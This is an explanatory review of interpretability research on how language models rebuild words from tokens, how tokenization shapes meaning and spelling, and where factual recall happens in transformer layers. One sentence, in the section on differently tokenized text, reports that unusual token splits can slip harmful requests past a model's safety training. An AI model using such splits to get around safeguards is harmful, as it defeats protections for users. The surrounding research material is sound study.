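Words split into more tokens take more layers to rebuild, though not in proportion. In Llama 2, the column at the last token reaches the 80% mark at layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words and layer 6 for six-token words. The middle columns pass along information from the first token. For example, ant + ic + ipa + tion and part + ic + ipa + tion differ only in their first token, so information about "ant" or "part" has to pass through the columns that follow. Busigin and Pinter tested this by overwriting the middle columns in the successful run with their counterparts from the failed run. The tokens at those positions are identical in both runs, so any damage must come from replacing what the columns had picked up from the first token. Canonicity fell by up to 9% in three-token words and up to 21% in five-token words. Each middle column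 passes the information along during a window of two or three layers, and the window moves about one layer deeper with each position.

The two steps appear in all twelve models tested, which come from eight families and have between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. The number of layers involved depends on how the model encodes position. Attention alone ignores the order of tokens, so developers have to supply that information. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position number and adds it to the embedding. Llama uses rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with position, so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. A third method, ALiBi, lowers the attention score in proportion to that distance.

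The table gives the first layer, counting from 0, at which patching the last column closes 80% of the gap.

| Position encoding | Models | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, Llama 2, Gemma 2, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-Neo, two GPT-2 models, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Size, depth and training data vary within both the rotary and the learned-absolute groups, and none of them separates the two. The tokenizer does not separate them either, because GPT-J, which has rotary encoding, uses the same GPT-2 tokenizer as all five learned-absolute models. The closest comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share a tokenizer and a training corpus. GPT-J reaches the 80% mark for two-token words at layer 1, and GPT-Neo reaches it at layer 5. However, they also differ in size, and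 nobody has trained two otherwise identical models to isolate the effect of position encoding.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head that uses relative positions can pick out the previous token in one step, while a model with learned absolute positions first has to work out which token is adjacent. They haven't tested this, and an analysis of GPT-2's weights complicates it. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split the attention scores of GPT-2 Small's first layer into parts that come from tokens and parts that come from positions. The position parts are higher for nearby tokens, even though GPT-2's design doesn't build in this preference. The token parts are higher for pieces that belong together. For the current token "iens", one head gives its highest scores in the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens to "sap" and "Al",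 the beginnings of "sapiens" and "Aliens". The same head links "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it helps to assemble names as well as words. The slower assembly in models with learned absolute positions may therefore have some other cause, or the preference for nearby tokens may be too weak to join the pieces in one layer.

### Words with no token of their own

Canonicity is measured against a word's intact token, so Busigin and Pinter could only study words that the tokenizer would normally keep whole. They acknowledge that this excludes the words for which detokenization matters most, such as rare words, technical terms and many names. The artificial splits are also unfamiliar to the model. The tokenizer never cuts "advanced" into advance + d in ordinary text, so training gave the model little reason to learn to rejoin those pieces, whereas the training data may have contained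 n + ort + he + astern thousands of times. Results on artificial splits could therefore overstate how often assembly fails in normal use. Low canonicity might not always indicate a failure, because a model could represent the word adequately in some other form.

The same concern applies to their early-warning probe. They used the average difference between successful and failed splits after layer 2 as a single direction for predicting success. On splits placed in Wikipedia sentences, a randomly chosen success scored higher on this direction than a randomly chosen failure 97% of the time. But they left out the middle 60% of cases, so the probe would do worse on a normal mix of words.

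*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds supporting evidence from three other models, which were given questions split into single characters. The whole tokens became readable from the models' internal vectors. When the researchers deleted each word's direction from the columns of its characters, starting in the early layers, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell substantially. Deleting it only in later layers made little difference. Blocking attention between a word's characters in the early layers also reduced recovery of the whole tokens and accuracy, as one would expect if attention first has to gather the pieces.

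Recovery scores are a poor guide to how well a model handles character-level input. Qwen2.5 7B recovered a little over half of the tokens, yet its accuracy on such input fell by only 2 to 9 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B recovered 56–71% and lost 31 to 36 points. Either some models can process this input without recovering every word, or a comparison with the input embeddings misses words that Qwen represents differently. The recovered units were again entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

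The best evidence on words that the tokenizer actually splits still comes from Kaplan and colleagues. They took the vectors that Llama 2 had assembled for such words, converted them into new vocabulary entries and trained two correction matrices, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% before. Across three datasets, the new entries made the input 10.5% to 14.5% shorter. A single vector can therefore replace several tokens with little loss of accuracy, at least for the words that the method could extract.

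Interpretability researchers already rely on these findings. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a probing study of word forms, represents every split word by the vector at its last piece because earlier work found word-level meaning there. That is a reasonable default, but it could be the wrong choice for some of the words that Kaplan and colleagues could not decode.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

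An assembled word isn't enough for tasks such as copying a password or a line of code, where the model has to reproduce the exact tokens. Earlier research had found *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text contains "waxwing", split as w + ax + wing, and "w" occurs again later. An induction head at the second "w" attends to the earlier "ax" and raises the probability that "ax" comes next. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found other heads that copy the word as a unit. They call these concept induction heads, and the earlier kind token induction heads. "Concept" here mostly means the meaning of a particular word or name, which is narrower than a category such as "dishonest".

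To find the concept heads, the researchers wrote a string of random tokens followed by a name or other multi-token item, then repeated the random tokens. Just before the item should reappear, they patched each head's output into a run where the first half of the prompt had been replaced. They measured whether the patch raised the probability of the item's second token. For example, the first two tokens of "waxwing" are "w" and "ax", so a head that promotes "ax" before the model has produced "w" is probably carrying the whole word. To find the token heads, they used random tokens instead of names and measured the probability of the next token. The two rankings of heads had little overlap.

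Token heads and concept heads also attend to different places. When Llama 2 is about to copy "windowpane", split as window + p + ane, token heads attend to "window", the next token to write, while concept heads attend to "ane", where the assembled word should be. If information about the pieces fades from the column of the last piece, token heads can still get it from each piece's own column.

Next, Feucht and colleagues disabled each group of heads by replacing their outputs with average values. Without the top concept heads, Llama 2 got worse at translating lists of words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the top token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy lists of English words in both cases, since either group of heads is enough for that task. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased sentences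 that it should have copied, dropping some phrases and reordering others. Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form. Feucht and colleagues compare this behavior to deep dyslexia, in which a brain injury can lead a patient to read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

Concept heads carry information that is largely independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish into Italian and patched them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Patching a different set of heads, which represent the task, changed the output language but not the meaning.

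The two routes overlap somewhat. One of the strongest token heads in Llama 2 also attends to the ends of words, and the split between the routes is weaker for single-token words. Results for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 were similar to those for Llama 2, but disabling token heads had less clear effects in Pythia, which had far less training.

In a follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the heads' weights to separate meaning from spelling within a single vector. They added up the matrices that the 80 strongest concept heads apply to their input and multiplied Llama 2's word vectors by the sum. They tested the results on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, which should land closest to Beijing. Accuracy was 80% with the transformed vectors and 47% with the raw ones. The same procedure with token heads worked better for changes of form,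 as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Making a noun plural worked with either set of heads, but changing "search" to "searches" worked only with the token heads, perhaps because a verb's ending reflects grammatical agreement more than meaning. The tests covered one model and only involved picking the right word from a limited list. Still, they suggest that two words can be close in one part of the residual stream and far apart in another, so a single measure of similarity between columns can mix meaning with spelling.

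## Where token boundaries still affect meaning and spelling

If a model removed every trace of token boundaries when it rebuilt a word from its tokens, it would never rate two words as more similar just because they share a token. This is hard to test in English because words that share a token often share a morpheme too. Shared tokens and shared morphemes are easier to separate in written Chinese.

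### Chinese characters and their first tokens

Chinese characters contain components called radicals, many of which hint at the meaning. The characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎), for example, share the grass radical at the top. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, a Chinese character usually takes three bytes. The people who assigned the codes in the early 1990s arranged the characters by radical, so characters with the same radical often begin with the same two bytes. In hexadecimal, "tea" is e8 8c b6 and "stem" is e8 8c 8e. GPT-4's tokenizer represents each character with two tokens, and both characters start with the token e8 8c.

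Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, calculated how well a character's first token predicts its radical. Two random characters have the same radical about 2% of the time. For characters that begin with the same token, the figure is about 70% with GPT-4's tokenizer, 94% with GPT-4o's and 92% with Llama 3's. The prediction fails when one radical's characters end partway through a block of codes and another's begin. For example, "camel" (骆) has the horse radical and "tailbone" (骶) has the bone radical, but they share their first GPT-4o token.

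Haslett ran six experiments on GPT-4, GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In the first, the models judged whether two characters contain the same radical. Haslett paired each test character with four others, one sharing both its radical and its first token, one sharing only the radical, one sharing only the token, and one sharing neither. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of match added to the chance of a "yes", after accounting for how similar the characters are in meaning.

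| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same radical | 57 | 37 | 19 |
| Same first token | 22 | 54 | 43 |

All three models had some knowledge of radicals, but shared tokens caused many errors. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered "yes" more often to pairs like "camel" and "tailbone" than to pairs with the same radical and different tokens. Their tokenizers keep more of the common characters whole than GPT-4's does, so Haslett had to test them on rarer ones, and the results don't show that they rely on tokens more than GPT-4 does.

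Asking about radicals might make a model focus on the parts of a character, so the next two experiments didn't mention radicals. When the models rated how similar characters were in meaning from 1 to 5, a shared first token raised the rating by 0.26 points for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Llama 3.1. In the third experiment, the models picked the odd one out of five characters, four of which shared a radical and a first token. They were 29 to 46 percentage points less likely to pick the fifth character if it also began with that token, again after accounting for radical and meaning.

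The fourth experiment suggests that radicals are harder to identify when a character is a single token, even though such a token has no misleading pieces. For pairs of characters with the same radical, GPT-4 gave the correct "yes" an average probability of 0.99 when each character consisted of three single-byte tokens and 0.22 when each was a single token. For GPT-4o the figures were 1.00 and 0.43, although only 17 of its three-token pairs had the same radical. The fifth experiment, another odd-one-out task, gave similar results. The models did worse on single-token characters even though these are more common in text and so should be more familiar. But three-token characters with the same radical nearly always share their first byte, so the near-perfect scores may come from matching bytes rather than deeper knowledge of the characters.

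The sixth experiment tested word endings in 12 European languages. One English group consisted of "fermenting", "professing", "captioning", "enveloping" and "whimpering". All five end in "-ing", but in GPT-4's tokenizer the final token is "ing" for the first four and "pering" for the last. GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the different final token 34% of the time, and Llama 3.1 picked it 26% of the time. When all five words also had the same final token, all three models were at about the chance level of 20%. The effect was significant in English for every model, but not in every language. It was much weaker than the effect of a real difference in suffix, which GPT-4 and GPT-4o detected more than 90% of the time. No answer is correct when all five words have the same suffix, so the token may have affected the choice only because there was no difference in suffix to detect.

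Haslett tested characters and words in isolation and expects the effect to shrink in full sentences. The experiments also don't establish whether tokens add the extra similarity each time a model processes a word, or whether training built it into the representation of the whole word. Both possibilities are consistent with Busigin and Pinter's description of early layers assembling a word's tokens into one vector, since the tokens can still influence that vector's direction.

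### Shared tokens and human reading

Tokens may be less alien to human language than these errors suggest. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025), in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, studied 17 languages using data on priming, the effect by which people recognise a word faster after reading a related one. French participants, for instance, took an average of 628 milliseconds to recognise *morphine* after *aspirine*, and 690 after *conclusion*. GPT-4o and Llama 3 split the drug names into morph + ine and aspir + ine, so the names share a token. About 12% of the related pairs shared a GPT-4o token and 14% shared a Llama 3 token. The researchers left out English, where almost no related pairs shared a token.

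Shared tokens inflated word similarity in both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings of how closely words were related with those from FastText, an older context-based model of word meaning. The correlation was 0.22 for pairs without a shared token and only 0.05 for pairs with one, because GPT-4o gave high ratings to token-sharing pairs that FastText treats as dissimilar. An odd-one-out task and a comparison of Llama 3.1's internal vectors gave similar results. The vector comparison is the least convincing of these tests because it averages over every token in both words, and a shared token such as "ine" starts from the same embedding in each. Some of the extra similarity may therefore be left over from the input.

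Yet the same tokens predicted how quickly people recognised words. Haslett and colleagues compared word pairs that end in the same token with pairs that share only the final letters. People were faster when the shared ending was a token, for all four tokenizers tested. Earlier research had found that a short shared beginning speeds up recognition while a long one slows it down. In these data, that pattern appeared only when the shared beginning was a token.

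A second kind of evidence comes from English word association, in which people give the first words that a cue brings to mind. When a cue has few near-synonyms, people more often respond with words that sound similar, as when "diurnal" prompts "urinal". Those responses tended to share tokens with the cue, and overlap in other strings of letters explained nothing more. The main analysis included only words with a single morpheme, so prefixes and suffixes can't account for the result. The priming analysis did not have this restriction, so part of its effect could come from suffixes that happen to be tokens. The effect on word association was also small, at most about a third the size of the effect of word frequency.

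Languages reuse many of the chunks that byte-pair encoding picks out, and people seem to have learned many of the same ones, so tokens are not entirely unlike human units. The models differ from people in how far they treat a shared chunk as evidence about meaning. GPT-4o's tokenizer starts both "intradisciplinary" and "intrusiveness" with "intr". A person who has just read the first word might recognise the second slightly faster without thinking that their meanings are related.

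### The same text in different tokens

A more direct test is to keep the text the same and change only how it is split into tokens. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one way, called the *canonical* tokenization, but its vocabulary usually allows many others, like the artificial splits in the word-rebuilding experiments. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with non-canonical tokenizations of the input. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

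| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some losses were much larger than average. OLMo 2's score on the easier half of a set of school science questions fell from 85% to 36% when the questions were split into single characters. Still, none of these models had trained on text split this way, so the results show considerable tolerance for unfamiliar token boundaries.

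Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, appeared to lack this tolerance. Given a question split into single characters, they produced strings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". But the base version of Llama 3.1 repeated oddly split words correctly 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the tuned version (92.0%). Both versions performed close to chance at telling an oddly split word from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both recognise the words but process them as if they contained typos. A base model continues the text in the same style, including the typos, while a tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the question looks like.

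Their training experiments support this. They tuned a small Llama model with and without the template that marks where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Without it, the share of common English words in the model's replies to single-character input fell from 79% to 7%. Instruction tuning thus seems to teach a model to reply normally to such input, while the ability to recognise the words comes from pretraining.

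In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 7B could recognize the same text when it was split into different tokens. They gave the model a Wikipedia passage in an unusual split, followed by the same passage in canonical tokens, and measured how well it predicted the second copy. Without the first copy, the average loss was about 2.5 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%, for the correct token. With the first copy, the loss was about 0.06 nats, a typical probability of 94%. The benefit grew during pretraining, so the model gradually learned to relate different token sequences that spell the same text.

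Models still don't treat different splits of the same text as fully equivalent. Jain and colleagues compared the vectors at the end of programming prompts in canonical and unusual splits. In every layer the team examined except the last, the vectors moved closer together during training; in the last layer, they moved further apart. Unusual splits also made the tuned OLMo 2 less reliable at writing code, although it solved a few problems only when the prompt was split unusually. Robustness to new splits rose along with general coding ability, so it is hard to tell whether later training improved robustness separately. The remaining sensitivity is also a security problem, because Geh and colleagues showed in 2025 that unusual splits can get harmful requests past a model's safety training.

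Moving token boundaries can even improve performance. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100 + 000 + 0, and the position of the ones digit within its group depends on the length of the number. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without retraining.

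*Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) makes a weaker claim, that models can mistake new tokens for a new word. Ayoobi and colleagues put brackets around words in news articles and told open models to replace only those words. Sometimes a model returned the same word in different tokens, such as un + bel + ievable for "unbelievable", which they call a phantom edit. In Gemma 3 4B, however, 72% of phantom edits swapped one single token for another, typically the versions of a word with and without a preceding space. The brackets alone might cause this, because a word directly after a bracket has no space before it and regains one when the model drops the bracket. Many phantom edits may therefore be failures to replace the word.

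### Why counting letters is hard

Asking how many r's there are in "strawberry" became a popular way to embarrass language models. A model receives tokens and not letters, but this doesn't make exact counting impossible, because the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out. If the pieces are str + aw + berry, then

$$\#_r(\text{strawberry}) = \#_r(\text{str}) + \#_r(\text{aw}) + \#_r(\text{berry}) = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.$$

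A vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and use them to count the letters in a word. But it has to learn those counts from text that rarely spells tokens out, then retrieve and add the right ones.

Models learn a good deal about spelling, possibly because it helps them connect related words that share no tokens. In GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, "dictionary" is a single token, while "dictionaries" is split into "diction" and "aries". Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes on 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Even in sentences unrelated to spelling, the probes could identify a word's first, last and most frequent letters from the model's representations of the word's own tokens, more accurately than guesses based on simple properties such as length. About 70%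 of this information was already in the token embeddings.

When the prompt asked about the letters, the probes could read more information in later layers at the position where the model answers, and this increase was larger in bigger models. In the smallest model, the last letter was easier to read at the word than at the answer position, while in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 the reverse was true. The probes could barely read word length at the word, so the models may work it out only when a prompt asks for it. Acharya and colleagues did no patching, so their results don't show which of this information the models use.

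A model can learn a token's spelling only if the token occurs often enough in training. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported "glitch tokens", strings that GPT-3 models could not repeat. The best known was "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When asked to repeat it, one model answered "distribute". The name was probably frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer but very rare in the text used to train the model, so training hardly changed its embedding. Developers can now search for such under-trained embeddings, and glitch tokens are mostly of historical interest.

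Models' lack of direct access to letters explains only part of their difficulty with counting them. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B how often the most common letter occurs in single-token words. Splitting the words into characters raised its accuracy only from 66.5% to 73.5%. *CharBench* (2025) likewise found that accuracy depends more on how many times the letter occurs than on how the tokenizer splits the word. Models that guess the same number regardless of the word could contribute to that pattern. Among the small models that Datta and colleagues tested, the Qwen and Gemma versions answered "1" to most questions, which is correct only when the letter occurs once.

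Newer open models do better, at least on short strings. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight of them, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, could give the length of a string. With four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy in the Qwen3.5 family rose from 70% at 2 billion parameters to 96% at 27 billion. Without examples, accuracy across the models that answered directly fell from 97.7% for one-token English words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. In models that reasoned first, it fell from 100% to 75%. Reasoning may help because a model can write a word out letter by letter and then count tokens, although the two groups contained partly different models.

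Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so this decline doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. A better comparison uses random strings of the same lengths as the English words. Tokenizers split these into pieces averaging 1.9 letters, compared with 3.2 for English. Across the benchmark, models did better on random input in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference. Larni and colleagues also asked models for the text between two numbered character positions in a document of several hundred words. The best model was right only 6.75% of the time.

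The evidence on leading commercial models is older and more anecdotal. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reproduces conversations from November 2025 in which assistants counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly but failed on slight variations. An extra r in the word and a distracting remark in parentheses were enough to make Gemini miscount. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If they had, a correct answer to it is weak evidence of a general ability to count letters. These are selected failures of models that their developers have since replaced, so they don't show how often the leading models of late 2026 miscount.

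## At which position a fact learned in training is recalled

To complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model has to use the name to recall a fact it learned in training. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, pair this prompt with a matching one about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". If each word is one token, the prompt has seven columns. The first five end with "Angela", so they can't contain anything specific to Merkel. The model could retrieve "German" in either of the remaining columns, "Merkel" or "is".

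### Causal tracing

Most later work on this question builds on causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that uses three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the intact prompt, and the researcher saves the vector in every cell of the grid.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Angela" and "Merkel". The noise is strong enough that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
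3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites one vector with its clean value, for instance the vector at "Merkel" after layer 15. The model computes everything downstream as usual.

The effect of the restored vector is

$$P_{\text{restored}}(\text{German}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{German}).$$

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "German" from 80% to 10%, and restoring one vector raises it to 45%. The effect of restoring that vector is then 35 percentage points, half of the drop the noise caused.

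Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through every position and layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector made a large difference at two sites. One was the final position in the last layers, as expected, since the model's answer is computed from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the vector after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring MLP outputs over a window of layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

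Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The recovery alone doesn't establish this, because a vector that merely identified Angela Merkel would also restore the answer if later layers could look up her mother tongue at the token "is".

In a further experiment, the researchers restored the vector at the subject's last token in a low layer but held the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values, and the restored vector lost its effect. The effect of restoring vectors from higher layers hardly depended on the MLPs, so by then the MLPs had already added something needed for the answer. This could be facts about the subject or the assembled name. Busigin and Pinter found that models in the group that includes GPT-2 finish rebuilding a three-token word somewhere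 between layers 8 and 14, just below the peak at layer 15.

### From the name to the answer in three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) cut connections instead of restoring vectors. In the Merkel prompt, this would mean stopping "is" from attending to "Angela" and "Merkel" over several neighbouring layers and measuring how far the probability of "German" falls. They tested about 1,200 prompts on each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The effect of the other words came in earlier layers than that of the subject whether the relation stood before or after the subject in the sentence.

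The researchers also converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of vocabulary entries. For "Iron Man", the top entries in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 entries were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. That share fell by about 88% when they removed the outputs of ten early MLPs, and by less than 30% when they removed attention outputs.

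From this they derived a route in three steps:

1. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the final position.
3. Attention heads at the final position use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

Before extraction, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so "German" would not yet stand out from the model's other associations with Merkel. At the final position, at least one attention layer's output had the answer as its top entry in 68% of prompts. MLP outputs did so in 31%.

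The subject's last token is an important source for this step, but extraction can occur without it. When the final position could not attend to that token, extraction still occurred in 38% of prompts, and when it could not attend to any of the subject, extraction occurred in 30%. Words after the subject can carry information about it to the final position. This cannot happen in the Merkel prompt, which has no words between the name and the final "is".

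### Several partial signals that add up

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) examines what individual attention heads contribute to the scores of possible answers. It finds that many heads promote wrong answers along with the right one, whereas the three-step route suggests that the model selects one attribute and ignores the rest. In Pythia 2.8B, some heads attend to the subject and promote its attributes whatever the question is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promotes "basketball". Other heads attend to the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the final position promote the whole category of answers that fits the relation.

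None of these signals has to be right by itself. With invented scores, the Merkel prompt might work like this:

| Candidate | From "Merkel" | From "mother tongue" | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2 | 2 | 4 | 71% |
| Berlin | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10% |
| French | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| Spanish | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10% |

With the signal from "Merkel" alone, "German" and "Berlin" would tie at 44% each. The signal from "mother tongue" raises "German" well above "Berlin", even though that signal cannot depend on Merkel, because the words come before her name.

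Chughtai and colleagues wrote their small set of prompts by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. They also studied mainly direct contributions to the output, which leaves out a head's effects through later layers. But if their account is even roughly right, looking for one position where the model recalls the fact is partly misguided, because the final score combines contributions from several positions.

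### When the relation and the subject take control

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measures the timing directly by patching the whole vector at the final position from one prompt into another. The receiving prompt might be "The capital of France is". If the vector comes from "The official language of France is" and the answer changes to "French", the final position already carries the relation in a form that controls the output. If the vector comes from "The capital of Japan is" and the answer changes to "Tokyo", the final position carries the entity or the finished answer. The experiments covered eight kinds of prompt, including facts about countries, plurals, past tenses and chemical symbols.

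The table gives the layer at which each kind of patch began to succeed reliably, meaning in more than 40% of cases at two consecutive tested layers.

| Model | Layers | Relation | Entity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

The relation thus takes control 10 to 16 layers before the entity does. This order held in all four models at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap depends on the threshold. At 50%, it shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers because the relation curves rise gradually.

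Meanwhile, the final position carries quite abstract information. Agarwal patched the vector at this position from "The official language of Japan is" into "The capital of France is". At the best middle layer, the model gave answers like "French" in roughly 80% to 85% of such cases and the donor prompt's own answer (here "Japanese") in at most 11%. So the vector at that stage encodes something like "name the language", and the model still gets the country from elsewhere in the prompt.

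Patching the entity's own column shows the answer's dependence shifting from that column to the final position. In early and middle layers, replacing the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan" changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, while patching the final position worked in about 2% of cases. In late layers, the entity patch worked only 2% to 4% of the time and the final-position patch 88% to 97%. The switch came at about the layer where the entity began to determine the answer in the first experiment.

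Agarwal concludes that the model already has the information and that the delay comes from moving it. That is hard to dispute for the entity's identity, but the evidence is weaker for the fact itself. Patching the entity's column at the bottom of the grid is the same as typing "Japan" instead of "France", so it must succeed whether or not the model has retrieved anything. The failure of late patches is more informative, because it shows that the rest of the model has already received the necessary information from that column by then.

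Hochman and colleagues come closer to finding the layer at which the model retrieves the fact. They froze the vector at the subject's position ("Angela Merkel") at a chosen layer, so that every later layer received the same vector from that position. For most facts they tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the model still answered correctly when they froze the vector in the early to middle layers. In their Merkel example, the model didn't need any updates to that vector after layer 9, though models also have backup routes through other layers. The subject's vector therefore seems to contain enough for later layers to get "German" from it well before the final position uses it, but those layers could still do part of the work of recalling the fact.

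### Facts that depend on a date

Many facts change over time. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single right answer unless the prompt specifies a year. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) examined how a model uses the year. Their prompts have the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and kept only facts for which the model gave different, correct answers for different years.

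They found two routes. In the first, the subject's tokens attend to the year in the early to middle layers, and the vector at the end of the name comes to represent something like "Ronaldo in 2020". When the researchers copied this vector into the prompt for 2010, Juventus's score rose, Real Madrid's fell, and the scores of his other clubs barely changed. A general "2020" component, which they estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, and the rest was specific to the person.

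The relation then affects which attention heads at the final position read this vector. Niwa and colleagues selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most with the relation and removed only what those heads carried over from the subject's last token. This changed the top prediction in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for random heads with similar contributions.

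The second route bypasses the subject, with the final position attending directly to the year from the middle layers on. The researchers added this signal from the 2020 prompt to the 2010 prompt and measured how much of the difference between the two answers' scores it restored. It restored 37% to 49% when the MLPs at the final position could change their outputs in response, and about 1% at most when those outputs were held fixed. The signal for "2020" alone contains no information about football clubs, so the MLPs have to use it to raise the score of Juventus relative to the other answer. So for these facts, part of the choice between stored alternatives happens at the final position.

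Niwa and colleagues compared the routes by letting only the positions they were testing attend to the year. In three of the models, the separate effects of the two routes added up to within 5% of their joint effect, and in the fourth the sum fell 7% short. Both routes helped on 73% to 82% of the prompts where at least one did. Together they accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's total effect, so other positions carry some of it.

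The balance depends on the kind of fact. For political and other offices that a person held, 64% to 75% of the two routes' combined effect came through the subject, compared with 20% to 46% for membership of a sports team. The same kinds of fact relied more on the subject in models that share little besides their general design. However, all the prompts were in English, and all put the year before the subject, an order that the route through the subject requires. In "Cristiano Ronaldo's club in 2010 was", the vector at "Ronaldo" could not take the year into account because the year comes later.

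### The same position in different model families

GPT-2 and GPT-J are old models, but Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*. The subject's last token mattered in the early layers across all four families, but which part of the layer was responsible seemed to differ. In the GPT and Llama models, restoring MLP outputs usually had the larger effect, while in Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs did. Choe and colleagues infer that Qwen models store many facts in attention.

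Their other experiments make that doubtful. When they restored a clean vector in Qwen2.5 1.5B but kept one MLP layer's output corrupted, the restored vector lost 84% of its effect. Keeping an attention layer's output corrupted instead reduced the effect by only 8%. They suspect that this test underestimates the role of attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. A third test, which set the outputs of several layers to zero, again pointed to early attention in most Qwen models, but it also pointed to attention in Llama 3.2 3B and gave inconsistent results for one of the DeepSeek models.

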